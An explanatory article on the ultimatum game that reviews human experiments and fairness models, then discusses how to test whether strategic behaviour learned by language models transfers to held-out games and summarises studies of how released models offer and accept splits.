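# Language models in the ultimatum game, and the game as a test of whether learned strategic behaviour transfers

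## The ultimatum game and how people play it

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money provided by the experimenter. If the responder accepts, each player takes the proposed share, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. The game has only one round, and the responder cannot make a counteroffer. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment with the game, and economists and psychologists have since published thousands of experiments with it and its variants. The game is famous because, when people play it, the outcome almost never matches the precise prediction of the standard theory of self-interested play.

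Researchers now put the same game to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that average offers across six models ranged from 7.5% to 67.9% of the sum. The study used the models as their makers had released them and did not train them on any game, so its results cannot show whether strategic behaviour that a model learns in one game carries over to another. The ultimatum game is an attractive way to test that harder question, but also an awkward one, because quite different motives can produce the same offer, as the human experiments show.

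### The rules and the equilibrium

Suppose the sum is $10, the proposer must offer whole dollars, and both players care only about their own money and know this about each other. We can solve the game by starting from the last move, which is the responder's. If the offer is $3, accepting brings $3 and rejecting brings nothing, so the responder accepts. For the same reason, the responder accepts any offer from $1 to $10. Only an offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, since they get nothing either way.

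The proposer can work this out in advance. If the responder would accept zero, the proposer does best to offer zero and keep $10. Otherwise, the best offer is $1, which leaves the proposer $9, or one cent if the money is divided into cents. Either way, the proposer keeps all or nearly all of the money. Economists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is optimal for each player at every point of the game, including points that actual play never reaches.

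Nash equilibrium is a weaker concept because it requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, even if a strategy would be irrational at points the game never reaches. It rules out almost nothing here. Suppose the responder's strategy is "accept $5 or more, reject anything less". The proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and given that offer the responder has no reason to change strategy either. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that a responder who wants money would not carry out if offered $3. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that such threats can support any division of the sum as a Nash equilibrium. They conclude that equal splits are less of a problem for game theory than rejections are. A responder who rejects $2 gives up $2 and cannot gain from doing so later, because the game ends there.

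The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's power to reject, so the second player receives whatever the first one gives. A selfish first player gives nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that people typically offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game. This difference is the usual evidence that proposers are partly guarding against rejection as well as being kind.

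Experimenters record the responder's behaviour in two ways. In the more common design, the responder sees one actual offer and accepts or rejects it. In the other, which economists call the strategy method, the responder commits to a plan before seeing any offer, often by naming the smallest amount he or she would accept. The strategy method yields more information per person, because accepting $4 doesn't show whether the same person would have accepted $2. Asking for a minimum, however, assumes that anyone who accepts $3 would also accept $6. Most people behave that way, though Güth and Kocher report that a few consistently reject offers of more than half. The choice of design also seems to affect behaviour. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) found higher offers and responders less willing to accept in studies that used the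 strategy method.

### What people offer and reject

The 1982 experiment was small. Güth had 1,000 German marks to fund it, and he and his two students had proposers divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer share, the percentage of the sum that goes to the responder, was 37%, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, also give results from a second session a week later, when the average offer share dropped to 32% and only 2 of 21 proposers split equally. Experience had moved proposers some way towards the equilibrium, but responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

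Two decades on, Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, the average rejection rate was 16.2%, and the median sum was $10. They excluded studies with hypothetical stakes, with a choice between just two or three splits, or with groups as players. The familiar figure of 40% therefore describes individuals playing the standard game for real money, and about two thirds of the samples were made up mostly of economics or business students. The figure is also an average of study averages. Most papers did not report how widely offers varied within a study, which Oosterbeek and colleagues say they would have liked to know.

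That spread is considerable, and the most common offer is an equal split rather than the average. Güth and Kocher call this finding extremely robust. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, and acceptance falls below that. Güth and Kocher say it quickly approaches zero for offers under 20%, which is too strong for some groups of players. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an economics textbook chapter, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States. Only 2% of the farmers accepted an offer of 10%, but 58% of the students did. In general, people often reject offers below 20%, but how often they do so varies between groups.

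Comparisons between countries suggest the same conclusion, though the results are quite noisy. Oosterbeek and colleagues collected results that included an average offer of 26% from 21 participants in Peru dividing $160 and one of 51% from 11 participants in Japan dividing $50. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Across all the results, responders' behaviour differed by region but proposers' did not.

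Offers also depend on where the money comes from. In most experiments it is a windfall to which neither player has any special claim, so half each is the obvious division. When Güth and a colleague auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, equal splits nearly vanished, and offers clustered around a third. Equal sharing also became less common when other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz. Equal splits are therefore a response to a particular setting rather than a fixed taste.

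There is also some doubt about whether people reason backwards at all. They may miss the equilibrium because they reason correctly and dislike the result, or because they never work it out. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment on a longer bargaining game, in which the sum shrinks with every round of offers. Participants had to open boxes on a screen to see how much money later rounds would hold. Many made their first offer without opening them, so they could not have reasoned backwards from those amounts. The one-round game takes so little calculation that preferences probably explain more of the departure from equilibrium there, but some players may still not have thought ahead.

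People who refuse $1 out of $10 to punish a greedy stranger might not refuse a month's wages. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested this in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, where a research budget could fund very large stakes. The study recruited 916 participants and used four sums, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, which were then worth about $0.41 to $410, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Earlier experiments had struggled to show how responders treat very low offers at high stakes because proposers made so few of them, so Andersen and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage low offers. They also let some participants earn money in a task beforehand to see whether having cash in hand affected the results, but it made no significant difference.

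The size of the sum did make a difference. As it rose, proposers offered a smaller share of it, though more rupees, and responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same proportion. At 20,000 rupees, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer. But rejections became this rare only when the stake was very large. At the second-highest stake, worth about a month's income, responders still rejected more than a quarter of offers, according to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

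Twenty-four people is a small sample for this conclusion. One rejection among 24 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rejection rate of up to about a fifth. Polachek and colleagues also relay a warning that the whole sample was modest for claims about how people in general respond to stakes. Proposers offered smaller shares at higher stakes, as in the meta-analysis, where going from the smallest sum to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowered the offer share by less than six percentage points. Because the instructions pushed proposers towards low offers, the Meghalaya offer shares can be fairly compared only with those of players who read the same instructions.

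### Inequality aversion

The best-known formal account of these results is the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It adds inequality aversion to an otherwise ordinary self-interested player: unequal payoffs count as a loss, whichever side of the inequality the player is on. For two players, the value that a player attaches to an outcome is

U = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0)

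where "own" and "other" are the two payoffs. The parameter α measures envy, the cost of each dollar by which the player is behind. The parameter β measures guilt, the cost of each dollar by which the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, is below 1 and does not exceed α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. With both at zero, the selfish player of the textbook returns.

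Set the sum to 1 and consider a responder who faces a share s below one half. Accepting leaves the proposer with 1 − s, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2s. The value of accepting is therefore s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players zero, with no inequality and a value of zero. The responder accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the sum. With α = 1, it is 1/3. Greater envy raises the threshold towards one half but never past it, so the model predicts that every responder will accept an equal split, which fits the evidence. Because β is below 1, the model also predicts that every responder will accept more than half, but a few people reject such offers.

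The same formula implies that a responder who rejects a share s must have an α above s/(1 − 2s). Rejecting 20% implies an α above 1/3, and rejecting 10% implies an α above 1/8. On the textbook figures above, α would exceed 1/8 for 42% of the American students and 98% of the Kenyan farmers.

For the proposer, guilt does the work. Offering a share s of up to one half leaves the proposer ahead by 1 − 2s, so if the responder accepts, the outcome is worth

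(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

Giving away a dollar costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two, so a proposer who is ahead changes their utility by 2β − 1 with each dollar given. If β is above 0.5, this is positive, and the proposer keeps giving until the shares are equal. Giving more than half would leave the proposer with less money and behind the responder, so the giving stops there. With β = 0.6 and a sum of $10, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the proposer, and an equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7, and an equal split is still worth 5. The proposer with β = 0.6 would offer half even if the responder could not reject, and so would also give half in the dictator game.

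The ultimatum game was part of what Fehr and Schmidt's theory had to explain from the start, so matching how people play it is a minimum requirement. Güth and Kocher, who describe the game as a guide for theories of this kind, counted 27 mentions of it in Fehr and Schmidt's paper. Games that did not shape the theory are a better test of it.

### How much a selfish proposer should offer

A proposer with no guilt at all may still offer a lot, because the equilibrium argument assumes a responder who accepts any positive amount and real responders do not. What a selfish proposer wants to maximise is the amount kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The acceptance rates in this table are invented, purely for illustration, for a sum of 100:

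| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance rate (illustrative) | Expected payoff to proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| 20 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 75% | 52.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The best offer is 40. Going from 30 to 40 costs the proposer 10 whenever the responder accepts, but it raises the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, so the proposer earns more on average. Going from 40 to 50 costs another 10 and raises the acceptance rate by only 5 points, so average earnings fall. Real data often lead to a similar result. According to Güth and Kocher, the most profitable offer given actual rejection rates is either around 40% or an equal split.

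The most profitable offer still depends on the responders. Against the American students in the textbook example, an offer of 10 would earn the proposer an average of 90 × 0.58, or 52.2, slightly more than the 50 that an equal split guarantees. Against the Kenyan farmers, the same offer would earn an average of 1.8. So two proposers who are equally selfish and equally good at arithmetic can still make very different offers if they expect different responders.

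This is why a single offer reveals so little about the player who makes it. An offer of 40 might come from someone who wants money and fears rejection, or from someone who feels some guilt as well. Adding the dictator game helps distinguish some players. A proposer with β = 0.6 gives half in both games, whereas a selfish proposer who expects the acceptance rates in the table offers 40 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. But a proposer with β = 0.3 who expects the same rates makes the same two offers as the selfish proposer, so these two games alone can't distinguish them.

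## What a held-out game can show about learned strategy

A model can learn to make equal offers without learning anything general about fairness. Suppose a developer rewards a model for offering $5 out of $10 as proposer. The model might learn to avoid unequal payoffs, to halve whatever sum it sees, or to always answer "5". All three rules earn the full reward, so more games with $10 won't reveal which one the model learned. Changing the sum to $60 would show whether it always answers "5", but detecting the halving rule requires a game with no sum to halve. Researchers therefore test models on a held-out game, which is one they left out of training.

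Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, make the same point with an imaginary dictator game. Eight people each have $20 to divide with someone else, and each gives away between $6 and $9. One prompt tells a language model to "randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9", and another describes it as self-interested but fair. If a researcher tunes prompts on half of the eight offers and tests them on the rest, both prompts may do well. But the first prompt fails in a dictator game with $5, because nobody can give away $6 or more. Testing on a random part of the same dataset only shows that a rule fits more data from the same source, so Manning and Horton test their prompts on games from a different source.

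### Held-out examples of the same game

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, held out 50 examples of the ultimatum game, but not the game itself. They tested whether a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could infer a user's preferences from a few examples and then train a small neural network to follow them when playing the responder. GPT-3's prompt contained up to ten proposed splits, each with the responder's decision and a label for whether the user approved. The labels followed a rule that the prompt did not state, such as rejecting anything below 30% of the sum, or anything other than exactly half. GPT-3 then judged the 50 held-out splits, which were random, and its judgments served as the reward for the small network.

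On average, GPT-3's judgments were right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple classifier that learned from the same examples. The two did about equally well with ten examples. GPT-3 did better when each had a single example and GPT-3 also had a short written explanation, which the classifier couldn't use.

The 50 test splits had new numbers, but the game, the role and the user's preference stayed the same, so a model that had learned a 30% threshold from the examples could apply it to the test splits too. The test splits were also not fully held out. Kwon and colleagues kept whichever version of the classifier scored best on them, which if anything raised its score, and they trained the small network on GPT-3's judgments of the same splits. This matters little for their own question, but the 91% is not evidence of how GPT-3 or the small network would play as proposer, or in any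 game other than the ultimatum game.

### Grades of novelty

A test can differ from training in at least six ways. The examples in this table assume a model that learned to offer half of $10 as the proposer.

| What is new | Example | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The sum is $64 | Whether the model learned a fixed amount |
| Wording | Two firms divide a joint profit | Whether the behaviour depends on words such as "proposer" |
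| Opponent | The responder will accept anything above 10% | Whether the offer depends on what the responder will accept |
| Role | The model receives an offer of $2 | Whether training on offers also changes rejections |
| Rules | After a rejection the proposer still keeps their share | Whether the offer depends on the threat of rejection |
| Game | Several players pay into a shared fund | Whether anything carries over when there is no offer to make or refuse |

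The table isn't a strict ranking, since a very different opponent may be harder to handle than a mildly different game. The dictator game could count as a changed rule or as a new game. A study should report each grade separately. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) does this for games in which a sender tries to influence a receiver's beliefs. It trained models to imitate receivers who update their beliefs in various ways, some of them biased. It then tested the models on 150 games with unfamiliar parameters and, separately, on three ways of updating that were absent from training. Both tests compared the trained models with the same models before this training. Training and testing both used persuasion games, so the study did not test transfer to the ultimatum game.

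A model that has successfully transferred a strategy may behave differently in a different game. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt try to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two people bargain. When several proposers compete for one responder, who can take the best offer, their theory predicts that the responder will get the whole sum, even if the proposers dislike inequality. A model with a strong enough aversion to inequality should therefore offer half in the ultimatum game and nearly everything in the competitive one. If it offers half in both, it has probably just learned to split the sum equally.

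### What six dispositions predict

The next table shows what a model would do if training had left it with only one disposition. Reciprocity means rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment. Recitation means repeating published experimental results, and its row uses the typical human figures in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*. As before, α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead.

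| Disposition | Offer share as proposer | Minimum acceptable offer as responder | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisation | Whatever earns most: close to zero if the responder will accept anything, about 40% against typical people | The smallest positive amount | Nothing |
| Equal-split habit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inequality aversion | 50% if β is above 0.5; otherwise it depends on the expected rejections | α/(1 + 2α), which is below 50% | 50% if β is above 0.5, nothing if it is below |
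| Unconditional generosity | A fixed share, say 40% | Zero | The same fixed share |
| Reciprocity | Enough to avoid rejection | Above zero, but lower if the proposer had no fairer option | Nothing, as there is no earlier kindness to repay |
| Recitation | About 40% | About 20% | About 30% |

A proposer who offers 50% may have an equal-split habit, be strongly averse to inequality, or be generous and happen to settle on half. The minimum offer the same player accepts as responder distinguishes these explanations. It is 50% for the habit, a third for inequality aversion with α = 1, and zero for generosity. This minimum also distinguishes the selfish proposer from the one with β = 0.3, which their offers alone could not do. Because α is never below β in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player with β = 0.3 has a minimum acceptable offer of at least 0.3/1.6, or about 19%, whereas the selfish player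 accepts anything.

Observing a model in both roles of the ultimatum game is sometimes not enough to identify its strategy. A payoff maximiser who expects typical human responders offers 40% and accepts any positive amount, which is also how a model behaves if it always gives away 40% and accepts any positive amount. The dictator game distinguishes them because the recipient can't reject the offer, so the payoff maximiser gives nothing.

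The standard dictator game is less useful for separating an equal-split habit from strong inequality aversion, because both lead to giving half. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a variant that helps separate them, in which the model starts with $100 and the other player receives four dollars for each dollar the model gives up. An inequality-averse model should give up $20, which leaves both players with $80, while a model that halves the sum gives up $50 and leaves the other player with $200.

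Reciprocity and weak inequality aversion can match in all three columns, since either may lead to an offer of 40%, the rejection of low offers and no giving in the dictator game. An experimenter can separate them by varying the offers available to the proposer. An offer of $2 out of $10 looks greedy if the only alternative was to offer $5, but kind if the only alternative was to offer $0. An inequality-averse responder treats the two cases alike because the payoffs are the same. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* examined human play in small ultimatum games of this kind and found that the proposer's alternatives affected responders.

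Recitation is harder to rule out, because a model that repeats human results will look like a model with human preferences in any game that people have already played and written about. Measuring the same games more finely can't distinguish the two.

### Measuring what training changed

A model whose strategic training left out the ultimatum game may still offer half for reasons that predate that training. A researcher should therefore measure its play before and after, with the same prompts. It also helps to train a second copy of the original model on the same amount of text, with the same answer format and settings but no strategic content. Any training can shift a model towards round numbers or shorter answers, which can look like a change of preference in a game where the answer is a number.

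Suppose a developer trains a model to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The ultimatum game is held out. The model's average offer share is 40% before training and 49% afterwards, which looks like a gain of 9 percentage points. The control copy, trained on questions about cookery, goes from 40% to 46%. The corrected change is

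(49 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 3 percentage points.

With these invented figures, training on cookery questions would have produced two thirds of the apparent transfer. Both copies began as the same model, so the starting value cancels out and the corrected change is the difference between 49 and 46. The measurement before training is still useful because it shows how far the control moved.

The three-point gap could also be noise. If each model gives 200 independent answers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the gap is 10 × √(2/200), or 1 point, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5. That interval accounts only for variation in the answers from these two trained models. A second training run on the same data might give a different gap, so the researcher should repeat the training as well as the questions.

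The researcher also needs to check that the models understand the rules. A proposer who answers "30" may mean to give $30 or to keep it, and mixing up the two turns a stingy offer into a generous one. To guard against this, the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* state that the number is the amount given. The researcher can test understanding directly by asking what each player receives if the responder rejects an offer of $30 out of $100. The original model, the trained model and the control should all get the same question, because training may improve a model's grasp of the rules without changing its preferences.

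The same prompts include a separate question about the responder's minimum acceptable offer, so one short test covers both roles. These answers would make the extra 3 points in the invented example easier to interpret. If giving in the dictator game also rose by 3 points relative to the control, and the minimum acceptable offer stayed near zero, generosity would be a likely explanation. If giving did not change, the model might have come to expect more rejections.

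### A game that every model has read about

The main objection to this is contamination, which means that a model's training text includes the test or writing about it. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and thousands of papers describe the ultimatum game, so we should assume that every large language model has been trained on descriptions of it. A developer can hold the game out of post-training, the later stage that teaches a model by examples or rewards, but cannot realistically keep it out of the text the model was first trained on. Manning and Horton think it is impossible in practice to keep a test set fully separate from a model's training, even for models whose parameters are public.

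Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to a study in which language models converged on shared names for things. Instead of developing a convention, the models might have recognised a coordination game and reproduced its well-known outcome. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models and asked what it resembled, most identified the type of game and the best move after a success. They doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure would still be recognisable.

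Recognising a game does not prove that a model is copying the published results. People who have studied economics also recognise the ultimatum game, and they still have preferences about money. Barrie and Törnberg argue that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is right. Some more direct evidence that familiarity matters comes from Kwon and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to pick out outcomes with properties such as equal rewards in four famous games. Its accuracy fell for most properties when they shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, and they suspected that GPT-3 had seen the usual versions in training.

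Contamination alone can't explain a gap between the trained model and the control, because both models' training data included the same papers. But it can change what the gap means. Training on the prisoner's dilemma might teach a model to give weight to the other player's payoff, or it might only make the model more likely to repeat what its training data said about cooperative people and less likely to repeat the textbook equilibrium. Either change could raise the offer share by 3 points, but only the first would be likely to help in a game that nobody has written about.

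### Generating new games

One remedy is to test models on games that did not exist when they were trained. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates two-player card games from a random seed. It varies the deck, the order of betting, the auctions and the chances to peek at hidden cards, then writes a rulebook for the model to read. In one of the games, each player holds three of eight cards and may peek at an opposing card between betting rounds, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Shadarevian and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised the solution to a new game. It can still use general strategic knowledge from training, which is what they want to measure.

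They then tested whether the ranking of models held up in games less like the original 50. On ten new games from the same generator, the ranking they had predicted in advance had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual one, where 1 would mean the same order. On ten card games with no betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. Six other games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 individually and 0.95 when pooled. A general ranking of chatbots did not explain the agreement, though with only ten models the estimate is imprecise.

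This is good evidence that strategic skill is not confined to one game. The study does not show that training on one game improves play in another, because it compared finished models and trained none of them on the generated games. It also did not include the ultimatum game. A training study could use the generator, however, by training models on some games and testing them on held-out ones.

No people played the generated games, so there is no human baseline. Shadarevian and colleagues instead compared the models with each other and, in 27 of the 50 games, with an exact equilibrium. The five strongest models they tested against the equilibrium broke even with it. The equilibrium is a sensible standard for betting games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the ultimatum game, rejecting $2 would count as a $2 mistake by that standard, although many people do it deliberately. The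 negotiation comes closer to the ultimatum game because both players can gain from a deal. Weaker models made all but one of the deals that left the accepting player worse off than no deal, but without human results we can't tell how often people do the same.

Researchers can collect a human baseline for new games by paying people to play them. Manning and Horton fitted prompts to a game in which players request an amount of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. They later defined 883,320 new games loosely based on it, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from people playing 2,416 generated games with two choices per player. Nash equilibrium was a weak substitute for this human data, since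 its predictions covered only 24% of the distance from random guessing to the best neural network. But in the games of Zhu and colleagues, both players choose at once and neither can refuse an offer. A comparable baseline for bargaining would need people to play generated games in which one side makes an offer and the other can refuse it.

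## What models offer and accept when they play for themselves or advise a user

To measure what training changes, researchers first need to know how models play without it. Three studies from 2026 tested more than 30 released models in total on the ultimatum game, without training them on any game. Developers rarely publish everything they used to post-train these models, however, so we can't assume that the ultimatum game was held out. The studies can still show whether a model that is generous in one setting is also generous in another.

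### Six models and four pairings

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. In half of the prompts the model played for itself, and in the other half it advised a user. The other player was either a person or another AI. These four pairings and the four stakes made 16 combinations for each role in the game. Every run began a new conversation, and no money changed hands.

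| Model | Released | Average offer share | Change in offer share per tenfold rise in the sum | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 7.5% | +0.3 points (not significant) | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 2025 | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 2023 | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
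| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig do not report how many answers they discarded. They kept only complete answers in which the two shares added up to the amount being split, which left 7,829 offers and 6,267 minimum acceptable offers. They started with 100 runs per combination and later switched to 50, but do not say which combinations got which number. Even 50 runs each would have produced 800 answers per model and role, but Llama 3.2 3B has only 597 as responder, so at least a quarter are missing, either because they failed the check or because some combinations were not part of the final set. If the answers that failed tended to be unusually high or low, the averages are biased.

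Llama 3.3 70B changed the most between playing for itself and advising a person. One regression estimates that it offered another AI 91.6% of $10 when playing for itself and 20% when advising, a drop of 71.6 percentage points. A more detailed regression, which lets the effects of stake and player type depend on each other, puts the advised offer at 7%. The drop is very large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

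Users opened their request with "I need your help with an economic problem", while the prompts for a model playing for itself had no such line. Those words may have steered the model towards the textbook solution. Araujo and Uhlig did not vary the opening line separately from whom the model was playing for, so the drop could come from the wording or from the model being more careful with a user's money than with its own.

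The type of opponent also mattered, but not in the same direction for every model. The DeepSeek model, a smaller network trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, offered people about half at every stake. It advised users to offer an AI about 10%. When it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from 54% at a stake of $10 to about 6% at $10,000. These lower offers would make sense if AIs accepted low offers that people reject, but when the same model played an AI responder facing a human proposer, it required at least 13% to 27%, depending on the stake, which is more than it advised users to offer an AI.

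Gemma did the opposite and offered people less than it offered other AIs. Its average response to higher stakes also combines two opposite trends. As the stake rose from $10 to $10,000, its offers fell from 50% to 5% when it played for itself against an AI, but rose from roughly nothing to about 86% when it advised a person facing an AI. These figures are again regression estimates, which can differ from the actual answers (one estimate for Llama 3.3 70B is an impossible offer of 101.7%). Still, the detailed regression accounts for 89% of the variation in Gemma's offers, so its play is quite predictable from the stake and the players, even though no obvious principle connects the cases.

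### What the models would accept

As responders, most of the models accepted low offers. GPT-5 mini accepted almost anything at every stake, which fits its own low offers and makes it the closest of the six to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mistral's minimum acceptable offer was about half the stake, but it varied a lot. Llama 3.2 3B also accepted only half or more, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it accepted very low offers.

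Llama 3.3 70B required a larger share as the stakes rose, but only when it played for itself against another AI. In that pairing, the smallest share it would accept rose from an estimated 2% of $10 to 53% of $10,000. In the other three pairings, the estimate stayed below 8%. People, by contrast, accept smaller shares as the stakes rise.

The usual theories do not easily explain the behaviour of the two most generous models. Inequality aversion rules out offering more than half to someone who would accept half, and an unconditionally generous player would accept any offer. Llama 3.2 3B offered two thirds on average but demanded half in three of the four pairings.

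The risk of rejection may partly explain the generous offers. Each model had to give a reason for its number, and many of the reasons for generous offers treated rejection as the main danger. In one run, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to make it more likely that the person would get something. That offer would earn more on average than an equal split only if the AI were more than five times as likely to accept $9 as $5, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it was.

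Some of the stated reasons contained mistakes. A few described the game as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing, and others recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games. Araujo and Uhlig also object to the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but that claim is defensible because any split can be one. They warn that the stated reasons may not have produced the numbers.

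They suspect that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare any model with its version from before this training, so the generosity could equally come from the original training text or from the small size of Mistral and Llama 3.2.

### How much money the offers lose

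Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts only offers of 25% or more. For an AI responder, they used the model's own average minimum in the same situation. Against a human, the best offer is therefore 25%, which leaves the proposer with 75%. A proposer who offers an equal split keeps 50% and gives up a third of the attainable payoff. One who offers 10% is rejected and gives up all of it.

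By this measure every model lost money. When it played for itself, Llama 3.3 70B lost 96% of the attainable payoff against an AI and 97% against a person, because it gave away nearly the whole sum. GPT-5 mini lost 8% against an AI but 60% against a person. Araujo and Uhlig take the greater losses against people as a further sign that training has made models too accommodating. But GPT-5 mini lost more against people because it offered them too little. It offered people more than it offered AIs, but still only about 18% of the sum, and most of those offers fell below the assumed threshold.

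The same problem affects the advice. When Gemma advised one person on what to offer another, its offers were so low that it lost 100% of the attainable payoff. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, it lost 96%. In that pairing, its offers and the minimum it set as a responder both averaged around 1% of the sum. Most of its offers fell just short of the threshold, and the measure counts each of these as a total loss. The figures therefore don't separate excessive generosity from excessive greed, and for GPT-5 mini a rounding difference can decide the result.

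Assuming a sharp threshold also overstates how much a proposer gives up by making a fair offer. With the illustrative acceptance rates used earlier, an equal split earns the proposer about 12% less than the best attainable payoff, compared with a third less under the 25% threshold.

### With and without the responder's veto

Polachek and colleagues tried to separate generosity from fear of rejection by asking ten models to play the dictator game as well as the ultimatum game. They used the instructions and four stakes from the Meghalaya experiment, and added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees. They also told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, about the average that some of the Indian participants had earned beforehand. They queried each model 150 times for every combination of game, wealth level and stake, for a total of 3,000 queries per model.

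The table gives each model's average over the five stakes, weighted equally. The study's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the table uses the names in the study's list of exact versions queried, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Queried | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 37% |
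| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | February to May 2025 | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2025 | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | February to May 2025 | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | February to May 2025 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | February 2025 | 35% | 5% |

The top five offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do. The only exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake, which offered 10% in the ultimatum game and gave 16% in the dictator game. The other five mostly gave more when the other player could not refuse. Polachek and colleagues call these models strategically unsophisticated and suggest they fail to distinguish a game with retaliation from one without.

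A model that overlooked the veto would treat the ultimatum and dictator games as identical and should give the same share in both. A model with a strong norm of equal division would also give the same share in both, even if it understood the veto perfectly, so matching offers would not distinguish the two explanations. Neither explanation predicts the gaps shown by GPT-4, which gave 49% in one game and 22% in the other, or Kimi K1.5, which gave 35% and 5%. Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to the norm, since it gave exactly half in the dictator game at three of the five stakes, but it never averaged more than 40% in the ultimatum game.

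The Meghalaya instructions, which encourage low offers, are a better explanation. The ultimatum version includes the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and then recommends that the proposer offer the minimum. The dictator version also recommends the minimum, but more briefly and without this argument. A model that follows advice more closely when the argument for it is longer would offer less in the ultimatum game. Giving both games the same advice, or none, would test this, but Polachek and colleagues did not do so.

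Another test shows how much the wording matters. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this instruction just before the answer. The repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points, enough to close the gap with its offers in the dictator game. It raised GPT-4's offers by 15 points and Opus 4.5's by 21. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell, to exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. If one repeated sentence can move a model from the unsophisticated group to the border of the other, the grouping is weak evidence of how well that model understands the game.

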